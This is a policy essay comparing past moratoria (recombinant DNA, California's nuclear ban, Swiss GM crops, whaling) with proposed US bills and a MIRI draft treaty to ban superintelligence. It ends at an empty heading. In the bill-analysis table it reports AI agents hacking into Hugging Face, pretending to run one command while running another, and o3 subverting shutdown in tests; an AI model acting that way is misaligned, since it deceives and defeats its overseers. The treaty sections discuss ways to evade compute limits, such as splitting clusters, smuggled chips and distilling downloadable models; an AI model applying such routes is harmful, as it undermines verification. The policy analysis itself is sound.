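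The people who lifted the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments were mostly biologists, many of whom wanted to do the experiments. They turned out to be right, but one correct judgement is weak evidence that scientists with a stake in the answer judge such things well. Ordinary citizens had a say in at least one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions, which the council made law. The board was a small version of the citizens' assembly that might help to judge public approval of superintelligence, and the process took less than a year.

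### California's ban on new nuclear plants

California's 1976 law has the most precise condition of the five. It forbids new nuclear power plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. A disposal site doesn't have to exist yet. The commission must report its reasons to the legislature, and either house then has 100 legislative days to reject the finding by majority vote. The law exempted plants already under construction, so two reactors at Diablo Canyon opened in the 1980s.

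The Energy Commission found in 1978 that the condition had not been met, and the ban was still in force in 2025. California had made its law depend on the federal government. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national waste site in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and Congress stopped funding it in 2011. Finland has meanwhile built a deep repository for its own waste. This doesn't satisfy California's law, which requires American approval, but it suggests that politics has been at least as large an obstacle as engineering.

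In June 1976, days after the governor signed the ban, Californians voted by about two to one against Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear power more severely. They never voted on the ban itself. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that California's aim was economic. A plant with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive.

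It is hard to tell how much California's ban on new reactors changed. Construction costs were rising, and American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, even in states with no ban. California could also burn gas or buy electricity from neighbouring states.

### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters and a majority in every canton approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The text they added to the constitution set an end date but no test of safety. Research and authorised imports of modified food and animal feed could continue.

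The government used the time to fund a national research programme on the benefits and risks. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the genetic modification itself, though it expected little economic benefit for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has now done so five times, most recently to the end of 2030. Many farmers like to advertise Swiss food as free of genetic engineering, and many consumers remain wary.

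The breaches have been minor and apparently accidental. Researchers found modified rapeseed growing wild beside railway lines and near the Rhine port in Basel, probably from seed spilled during transport.

Swiss voters evidently considered more than safety. A supporter of the public condition could call this a success, because elected representatives have had to renew the ban every few years and could have let it lapse. An opponent could answer that if favourable evidence about a fairly ordinary crop didn't change the outcome, no scientific finding about superintelligence would.

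### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission, whose members are governments, voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The rule required the commission to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider new limits.

Scientists at the International Whaling Commission developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could kill without endangering a stock, and tested it in computer simulations. When the commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method in principle the next year but wouldn't use it until members had agreed on inspection rules, which they never did. By then, many governments opposed whaling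 even where whales were plentiful. In 2018 a majority of voting members endorsed a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary.

The voting rules also make the ban hard to lift. Changing the catch limits requires three quarters of the votes cast, so if 80 members voted, 21 could keep the ban in place. The same rule had made the ban hard to adopt in 1982, when it passed by 25 votes to 7. Such a rule gives a large advantage to whichever side wins first.

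Governments that disliked the moratorium on commercial whaling found legal ways round it. The whaling convention lets a member exempt itself by objecting in time. Norway did so and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the whaling commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure but continued to hunt under the convention's exception for science. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify for the exception and broke the moratorium. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

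### The five cases compared

| | What would end it | Who decides | How long it has lasted | Known breaches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | Resolved safety issues and broad societal consensus | Nobody named, so national governments in practice | 11 years since the 2015 summit | Three children in China | Continues, with laws in 70 countries |
| Recombinant DNA | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists at Asilomar, then the NIH | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the guidelines | None during the moratorium | Graded safety rules replaced it |
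| New nuclear plants in California | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of waste | State Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | About 50 years | None | Still in force in 2025 |
| Modified crops in Switzerland | A date, which parliament keeps moving | Voters at first, then parliament | 21 years | Stray plants from spilled seed | Extended to the end of 2030 |
| Commercial whaling | New catch limits after a scientific assessment | Member governments, by a three-quarters majority | About 40 years in force | Japan's Antarctic hunt, as well as legal exemptions | Continues, but three countries resumed whaling |

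### Do temporary bans become permanent?

Four of the five moratoria have lasted longer than their drafters probably expected. This gives some support to Nick Bostrom's worry that a pause could turn into a permanent ban, but a moratorium that continues because nobody has met its condition is working as intended. That is true of the moratorium on heritable editing, which scientists still can't do safely, and of California's ban, at least as the law is worded.

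The Swiss and whaling moratoria are better evidence for the objection. In both cases scientists produced roughly what the politicians had asked for, and the politicians kept the ban for other reasons. The Swiss parliament needed a new majority each time it extended its moratorium, so the moratorium probably reflects what Swiss people want. The whaling ban could survive even if most member governments wanted to end it. A ban on superintelligence could become permanent in either way, but it would be undemocratic only if it continued against the wishes of the majority.

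Some moratoria have ended, though not always because their conditions were met. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017 once it had adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals. Several states had nuclear bans like California's, but Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016 and Kentucky relaxed its own in 2017, before the United States had the permanent waste site that the bans originally required. The state examples suggest that legislators may drop the condition once a technology becomes attractive enough, a danger that critics of the 2025 statement rarely mention. For superintelligence, this seems to me at least as likely as a ban that lasts forever.

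Five cases are too few to show reliably how often conditional moratoria end, and people remember long moratoria better than ones that ended quietly. The cases do offer some help with drafting a law. The recombinant DNA letter named a meeting, a committee and a rough date, and the moratorium ended soon after the meeting. The whaling ban also had a review date, but no government had to act on the result. A law on superintelligence could require a named body to publish its findings every two years and the legislature to vote on them. An automatic expiry date, as in Switzerland, would do more to keep the ban from becoming permanent, but it would be reckless because the technology might still be unsafe when the date arrived.

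### Do bans on useful technologies hold?

These moratoria have mostly held. In 11 years there has been one known case of a scientist editing embryos for pregnancy, nobody has built a forbidden reactor in California, and Swiss farmers don't grow genetically modified crops commercially. The whaling ban has been the least effective, but Norway and Japan together now usually kill fewer than 1,500 whales a year, compared with the tens of thousands that whalers killed annually in the early 1960s. Much of that decline came before the ban, because so few whales were left.

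However, people who obeyed these bans gave up fairly little. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for example, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease. Californians had other sources of electricity, the Swiss could import feed, and most countries had already stopped eating much whale meat. Recombinant DNA was the only one of the five with enormous commercial value and no good substitute, and its moratorium lasted seven months.

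A ban on superintelligence is therefore more likely to hold if the permitted AI is good. Max Tegmark argues that companies lose less by stopping at ordinary systems if those systems can discover drugs and write software. But a company or government that wants superintelligence in order to beat a rival won't accept a tool the rival also has.

### Where the comparisons fail

None of the five moratoria asked governments to give up a decisive military advantage. The nearest warning comes from the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to improve them. Civilian scientists were keeping to their voluntary moratorium at about the time this programme began. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, unlike later agreements on chemical weapons, so the Soviet case doesn't prove that governments would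 cheat on a treaty with good verification. It does show that scientists keeping to a moratorium is poor evidence of what their governments will do.

Superintelligence looks easier to control than embryo editing, at least for now, because only a handful of companies can train frontier AI, whereas many fertility clinics could attempt embryo editing with fairly cheap equipment. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the postponed experiments, and most of the American ones depended on the NIH for money. The leading AI companies depend on private investors, so no single funder has the power over them that the NIH had over those laboratories. Switzerland and California controlled only their own territory, but neither had to worry much about what happened elsewhere. A country that banned superintelligence alone would still be in danger from systems built in other countries.

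Some violations are also easier to detect than others. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and inspectors can test a field of maize. But a gene-edited child looks like any other, and whaling fleets work far from land. Before the moratorium, Soviet whalers killed nearly 180,000 more whales than their government reported, and this stayed secret for decades. AI falls between these cases, because a large data centre is as visible as a power station but the calculations inside it are harder to observe.

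The earlier moratoria differ most from a ban on superintelligence in how much harm a single breach could do. One illegal whale hunt doesn't end a species, regulators could shut down an illegal reactor, and farmers can usually remove stray rapeseed. He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed three children and could affect their descendants, but it left almost all of the human gene pool unchanged. Only the recombinant DNA scientists feared something like an uncontrollable escape, and luckily the danger proved small.

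A ban can therefore succeed by the standards of these cases and still fail for superintelligence. Heritable editing has had one known violator in 11 years. If a ban on superintelligence had violations at the same average rate, it would have only about a 16% chance of lasting 20 years without one. One case is far too few to establish a rate, and a rogue scientist couldn't build a superintelligence with the resources of a fertility clinic. But if the first violation could be irreversible, enforcement would have to prevent it, whereas China could punish He after the children were born.

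## Draft laws in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed several laws to stop dangerous AI before anyone builds it. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), introduced on 23 September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the 2025 statement calls for a ban only until scientists agree it is safe and the public approves.

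### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September had set a lower threshold, covering systems that only matched people and even systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The new wording is closer to that of the 2025 statement, but "human cognitive performance" could still mean that of a typical adult or that of the best specialists, which are very different standards.

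The bill also bans systems that might be steps towards superintelligence. As Del Schlangen explained in the magazine Reason in November, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) give five of them:

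- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- hacking into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is presumably subverting shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed this among the abilities the sponsors wanted to ban.

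The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in under 12 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models above that threshold. The pause would therefore affect every frontier developer and some companies well behind the frontier.

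The moratorium would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would be advised by a board of AI experts and would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

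People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen points out that the law would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The United States would use policies such as export controls to stop anyone from building it abroad.

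### What would end the ban and the pause

Neither scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe nor public approval, the statement's two conditions, would end the ban or the pause. Experts would advise the new department, but they would not have to agree that superintelligence was safe before either measure ended. Sanders said that people in America and throughout the world "must determine that future", but Americans would influence it only through ordinary elections, and people elsewhere would have no say.

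A permanent ban is not necessarily stricter than a conditional one, because a legislature can repeal it. Congress could legalise superintelligence while nobody knew how to control it, much as Wisconsin repealed its nuclear ban before the country had a permanent waste site. A safety condition in the bill wouldn't bind a later Congress either, but it would give opponents of repeal an agreed standard to cite. At least one of the bill's supporters may want something closer to a moratorium. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

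The condition for ending the pause depends on hiring and paperwork and has little to do with safety. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked them could appoint people from the industry and issue weak rules within months. Even a president acting in good faith would probably need years to meet the condition. Congress created the much smaller Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If chip production continued during a similar delay, the pause would create a hardware overhang.

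### Would the bill outlaw AI already in use?

Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would make today's AI illegal because of what later AI might do. GPT-6 Astra is a reasonable test case. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. The table below applies each clause to Astra, using evidence from other recent models where there is little about Astra itself.

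| Clause | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Arguably, if the comparison is with a typical adult, but probably not if it is with specialists | It is excellent at mathematics, but expert reviewers have rejected research papers written by frontier agents |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Almost certainly not | METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low |
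| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably | AI has sped up Anthropic's own research considerably |
| Hacks into computers | Almost certainly | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Helps people design weapons of mass destruction | Depends on how much help counts | A good chemistry tutor gives some help |
| Deceives humans | Almost certainly | Some of OpenAI's agents pretended to run one command while running another |
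| Modifies its own functions | Probably, if it has access to its own software | Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a stronger Claude model |
| Subverts shutdown commands | Unclear | An earlier OpenAI model, o3, sometimes did so in tests |
| Took 10^25 or more operations to train | Almost certainly | GPT-4 probably took more than that |

Schlangen is mostly right. The two definitions of superintelligence would probably not cover today's models, but the list of precursor traits would, since a model needs only one of them to be covered. Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in September that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on their own list.

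The clause covers systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research as well as those that automate it. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and most people would call that a great acceleration. Current models could therefore count even if, as a defender could argue, automating research means automating the whole process. No model does that yet, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August.

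The sponsors could also say that they intend to ban such systems, because a model that breaks into other companies' servers is already dangerous. In their summary, the new department supervises the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that they expect companies to repair existing models and keep them. But finding a security hole takes the same programming skill whether the owner wants to fix it or a thief wants to exploit it, so removing the dangerous ability might ruin the useful one. A ban on possession would also complicate repairs, because the company would be breaking the law while it worked on the model.

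The clause about deception is the broadest. A small chatbot that can bluff at cards can deceive humans, and anyone who downloads one possesses it. Prosecutors would surely not charge people for having a chatbot that plays cards, but a law under which people could face 20 years in prison shouldn't depend on prosecutors' good sense. Limiting the list to systems above the compute threshold would solve much of this problem, though the list would still cover Astra.

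### Defining superintelligence in law

Lawmakers need a definition of superintelligence that applies before such a system exists. If the law bans any system that outperforms people at most tasks, a developer may only learn that a system is illegal by building and testing it, which is the step that supporters of a ban fear. Nuclear treaties avoid this problem by controlling the material for a bomb. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and uranium enriched to 20% or more has few civilian uses. The list of precursors takes the same approach, but its traits have no comparable numerical thresholds, and many have valuable civilian uses.

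Adding a numerical limit to the bill would be of limited help. If the law had banned AI that more than doubled the speed of a company's research, a court couldn't have told whether Anthropic was obeying, because METR's confidence interval for the company ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. The estimate also describes the progress of a company that uses many people and models, while the bill would ban a trait of a single system.

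Training compute is much easier to measure, but a fixed threshold weakens as methods improve. If the number of operations needed for the same result halved every year, a developer three years from now could stay just below 10^25 operations and build a system that would take almost 8 × 10^25 today.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938). According to CongressDocket, the bill describes superintelligence by its long-term autonomy and superhuman cognitive performance, but defines advanced AI as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a government evaluation programme, and the U.S. Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million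 a day for those that deploy a system without complying. Basing these penalties on a numerical threshold has the advantage that developers would not be punished under a vague description of superintelligence.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, called the bill a great first step but objected that companies wouldn't have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection because it began with research models that OpenAI was still testing.

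Other drafts define dangerous AI by its possible effects or by its mental traits. A private member's bill in Britain covers AI that could seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the bill unlikely to pass. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, went further in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposing to include AI that "may possess" indicators of self-awareness or ambition. Scientists have no accepted test for self-awareness, and a machine without it could be just as dangerous. The British wording is better because it concerns what a system could do to people, but developers still could not tell in advance which training run would break the law.

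A more workable law would probably use compute to decide which companies must submit their plans, then let a regulator stop particular projects after testing the companies' earlier systems. Prison sentences could apply to people who knowingly disobeyed the regulator. S. 5493 already contains most of this in its system of charters and approvals, so dropping or narrowing its list of precursors would leave the rest in place.

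### Acting before other countries do

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Alliance therefore accepts that the danger is real and objects mainly to the method.

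Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the fear that China would continue while American companies stopped.

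President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, American companies could stop for a while without losing their lead. But a pause of several years might use up the lead, and a permanent ban certainly could if other countries kept building. The bill requires the government to seek agreements abroad, but the pause and the ban would apply whether or not it gets them. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, stopping only the leader can make disaster more likely.

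The sponsors also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and present the bill as enforcing those promises. This is a fair argument for the temporary pause but a weaker one for the permanent ban, because the companies never promised to give up a superintelligence they could make safe.

### Banning self-improving AI

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a different bill less than a week later. The Human Control Over AI Act would ban building AI that improves itself until the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency had given its approval. Violators would face criminal penalties, as Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of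 a wider plan to regulate the industry.

Khanna's bill is closer in structure to the 2025 statement than S. 5493 is, because it would require safeguards before the ban ended. But federal officials would judge the safeguards without needing a scientific consensus, and the public would have no separate say. The bill also bans a method of building superintelligence rather than superintelligence itself. Developers could still legally build it through ordinary human research, though that might take much longer, which would give governments more time to react.

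In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that would apply "until we have better control on the situation", a loose version of the safety condition. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. Schlangen objects that S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

The effect of a ban on self-improvement would depend almost entirely on how the law defines the term. If it covers any use of AI to build better AI, every leading company already does it, and a ban would take coding assistants away from their engineers. If it covers only AI improving AI with no human involvement, a company could comply by paying one employee to approve each step without reading it. A sensible rule would fall between the two, for example by requiring people to understand and approve each change to how a new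 model is trained. Regulators would then need access to the companies' internal records to check that the approvals were real.

### Banning new data centres

Sanders had introduced a blunter bill in the Senate in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) (S. 4214), which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supported in the House. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections.

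The later law that the bill requires would have to cover far more than superintelligence. The bill, a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the 2025 statement and names the "future of humanity" among the things that need protection, but it also quotes Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things". According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the later law would have to prevent data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment, deny them federal subsidies and require union labour. It would also have to let people approve or reject data centres in their own communities.

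That last requirement is the closest any of these bills comes to requiring public approval of superintelligence, but it concerns only buildings. A town could reject a data centre because of the noise and have no view on superintelligence, or welcome one for the tax revenue even if it trained a system dangerous to the whole world.

The data centre bill is by far the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can see a construction site and nobody has to define intelligence. By limiting hardware, it would also reduce the overhang when the moratorium ended. But it would block new data centres that serve hospitals too. It would slow the development of superintelligence but not prohibit it, since companies could keep training better models in their existing data centres.

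The proposals differ most in what they would stop and what would let it start again:

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| S. 5493, ban | Superintelligence and its listed precursors | Nothing short of repeal |
| S. 5493, pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
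| Khanna's bill | Self-improving AI | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement | "Better control", which Casar has not defined |
| S. 4214 | New and upgraded AI data centres | A law that meets a long list of requirements |

### Prospects in the next Congress

None of these bills is likely to pass in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any still pending then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. When Sanders and Casar unveiled S. 5493, ABC News reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder AI rules.

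Before the midterms, Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes hearings and committee votes much easier to get. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump is unlikely to sign a ban after telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

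Casar hopes that a narrow bill could attract some Republicans. There is some support on the right, as Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement and attended a September conference on AI with Sanders. But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and Republican members would have to defy a president of their own party. They have occasionally done so, as in January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill. Casar's best chance may therefore be to attach a short ban on self-improvement to a bill that members badly want to pass.

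A law that regulates frontier AI without banning superintelligence seems more likely. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of one in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* defines terms used for regulation and inspection, such as catastrophic risk, frontier developer and independent verification organisation. Such a law would be a form of pacing at most. It could still help a later prohibition by giving the government inspectors and evidence beforehand. Under S. 5493, the government would have to build up both from nothing during the pause.

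## A draft international agreement and how compliance would be checked

An American law can't stop a developer in another country, so a lasting prohibition on superintelligence would need an international agreement. In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, researchers at MIRI, published a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They present it as one way to carry out the 2025 statement and describe its numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

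The draft largely avoids the definition problem in the American bills. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody would have to prove that a system met this definition. Countries would accept limits on training, chips and research, and any unauthorised project that broke the training limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

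### Who would run it

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful countries might join later. The council could act only if all its members agreed. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, review training runs and decide which research was too dangerous. Either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

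Taiwan is a difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as a province. The paper suggests copying an existing arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its reactors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

### The limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by size:

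- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
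- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The paper counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

The ceiling is very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute to train as the draft would allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. The draft would therefore allow at most about 1% of what leading companies already use, and a tenth of the level at which S. 5493 would pause work. It would also restrict far more than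 the 2025 statement, which thezvi reads as leaving ordinary AI development alone. The drafters chose a low ceiling because nobody can predict what size of model will be dangerous, and because they expected training methods to improve before any treaty came into force.

A limit on training is useless if people can break it in secret, so the draft also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than most hobbyists would spend. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use half of that capacity, so 16 of them manage 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second. The time they need to reach each threshold is:

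10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

The paper gives figures of 7.3 days and two years because it assumes a less precise number format, in which the chips work twice as fast. On either assumption, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could easily reach the range that requires approval but would need years to reach the forbidden one. The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes and the date by which the paper expects authorities to have registered clusters that large.

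| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 8 months | 63 years | Never |

The timetable is well designed because, for all but the very largest clusters, authorities would register clusters of each size before their owners could finish a forbidden training run begun on the day the agreement took effect. But the draft gives countries only 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, so a country that kept to the realistic timetable would be in breach for well over a year.

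### How fast a fixed threshold loses its force

Suppose the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run of C operations would achieve what takes C × g^t operations today. The draft agreement uses an assumed value of 3 for g, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to that.

The newest estimate is slightly lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year (0.92 log points), with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This figure mainly measures how cheaply people can run a model of a given ability, but it also includes some estimates about training. Estimates for training alone can be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval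 from 2 to 50.

MIRI revised its view of algorithmic progress a month after publishing the draft. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that matching an earlier model's abilities became 16 to 60 times more efficient per year from 2023 to 2025. It predicted a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This rate differs from the speed at which the best models improve, but it is relevant to anyone planning to evade the agreement by catching up with existing models.

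| Yearly improvement | Source | A 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 run after | One year on 16 H100s matches today's 10^24 run after | One year on 16 H100s matches today's 10^26 run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 5 years | 18 months | 6.5 years |
| 3-fold | The draft's assumption | 4 years | 15 months | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2 years | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 18 months | 6 months | 2 years |

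So a fixed ceiling would let developers legally rebuild today's frontier AI after somewhere between 18 months and five years. Today's frontier AI isn't superintelligence, so that alone wouldn't be a disaster, but the improvement would continue. The technical body could lower the ceiling, but it would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters too. To give the same protection, that limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one after three years at Tadepalli's rate, or after about 14 months at Epoch AI's. Soon afterwards inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which the authors doubt anyone could do and think nobody should.

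These rates may not continue under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier estimate put a decade of progress at a factor of 22,000, but for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP the factor may have been only about 20. If this pattern holds, a ceiling on the size of training runs would also limit the benefit of new methods. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a factor of only about 2.2 a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's ceiling, so Epoch AI warns that extending the results that far is speculative.

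Epoch AI, however, thinks much of the measured progress came from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. In one early example, a small model that learned from a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of the original compute. Someone could do the same with powerful models that are already free to download, without discovering anything new.

### Finding the chips

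Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. That much power requires substations and power lines, which satellites can photograph. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

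For small clusters, authorities would require owners to report their chips and manufacturers to open their sales records. Governments could pay people to hand in chips, and police could pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors can't rely on sales records to find smuggled chips. The paper estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project with only 1,000 of these could pass the 10^24 ceiling in about three weeks. An owner might also divide a large cluster into groups of 16 chips and connect them over a fast network. The draft forbids this, but if inspectors can't find one such group, they would also have trouble finding 60.

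New chips are much easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking would become harder if China's own chip industry grew.

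The council could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year, which would reduce the hardware overhang.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

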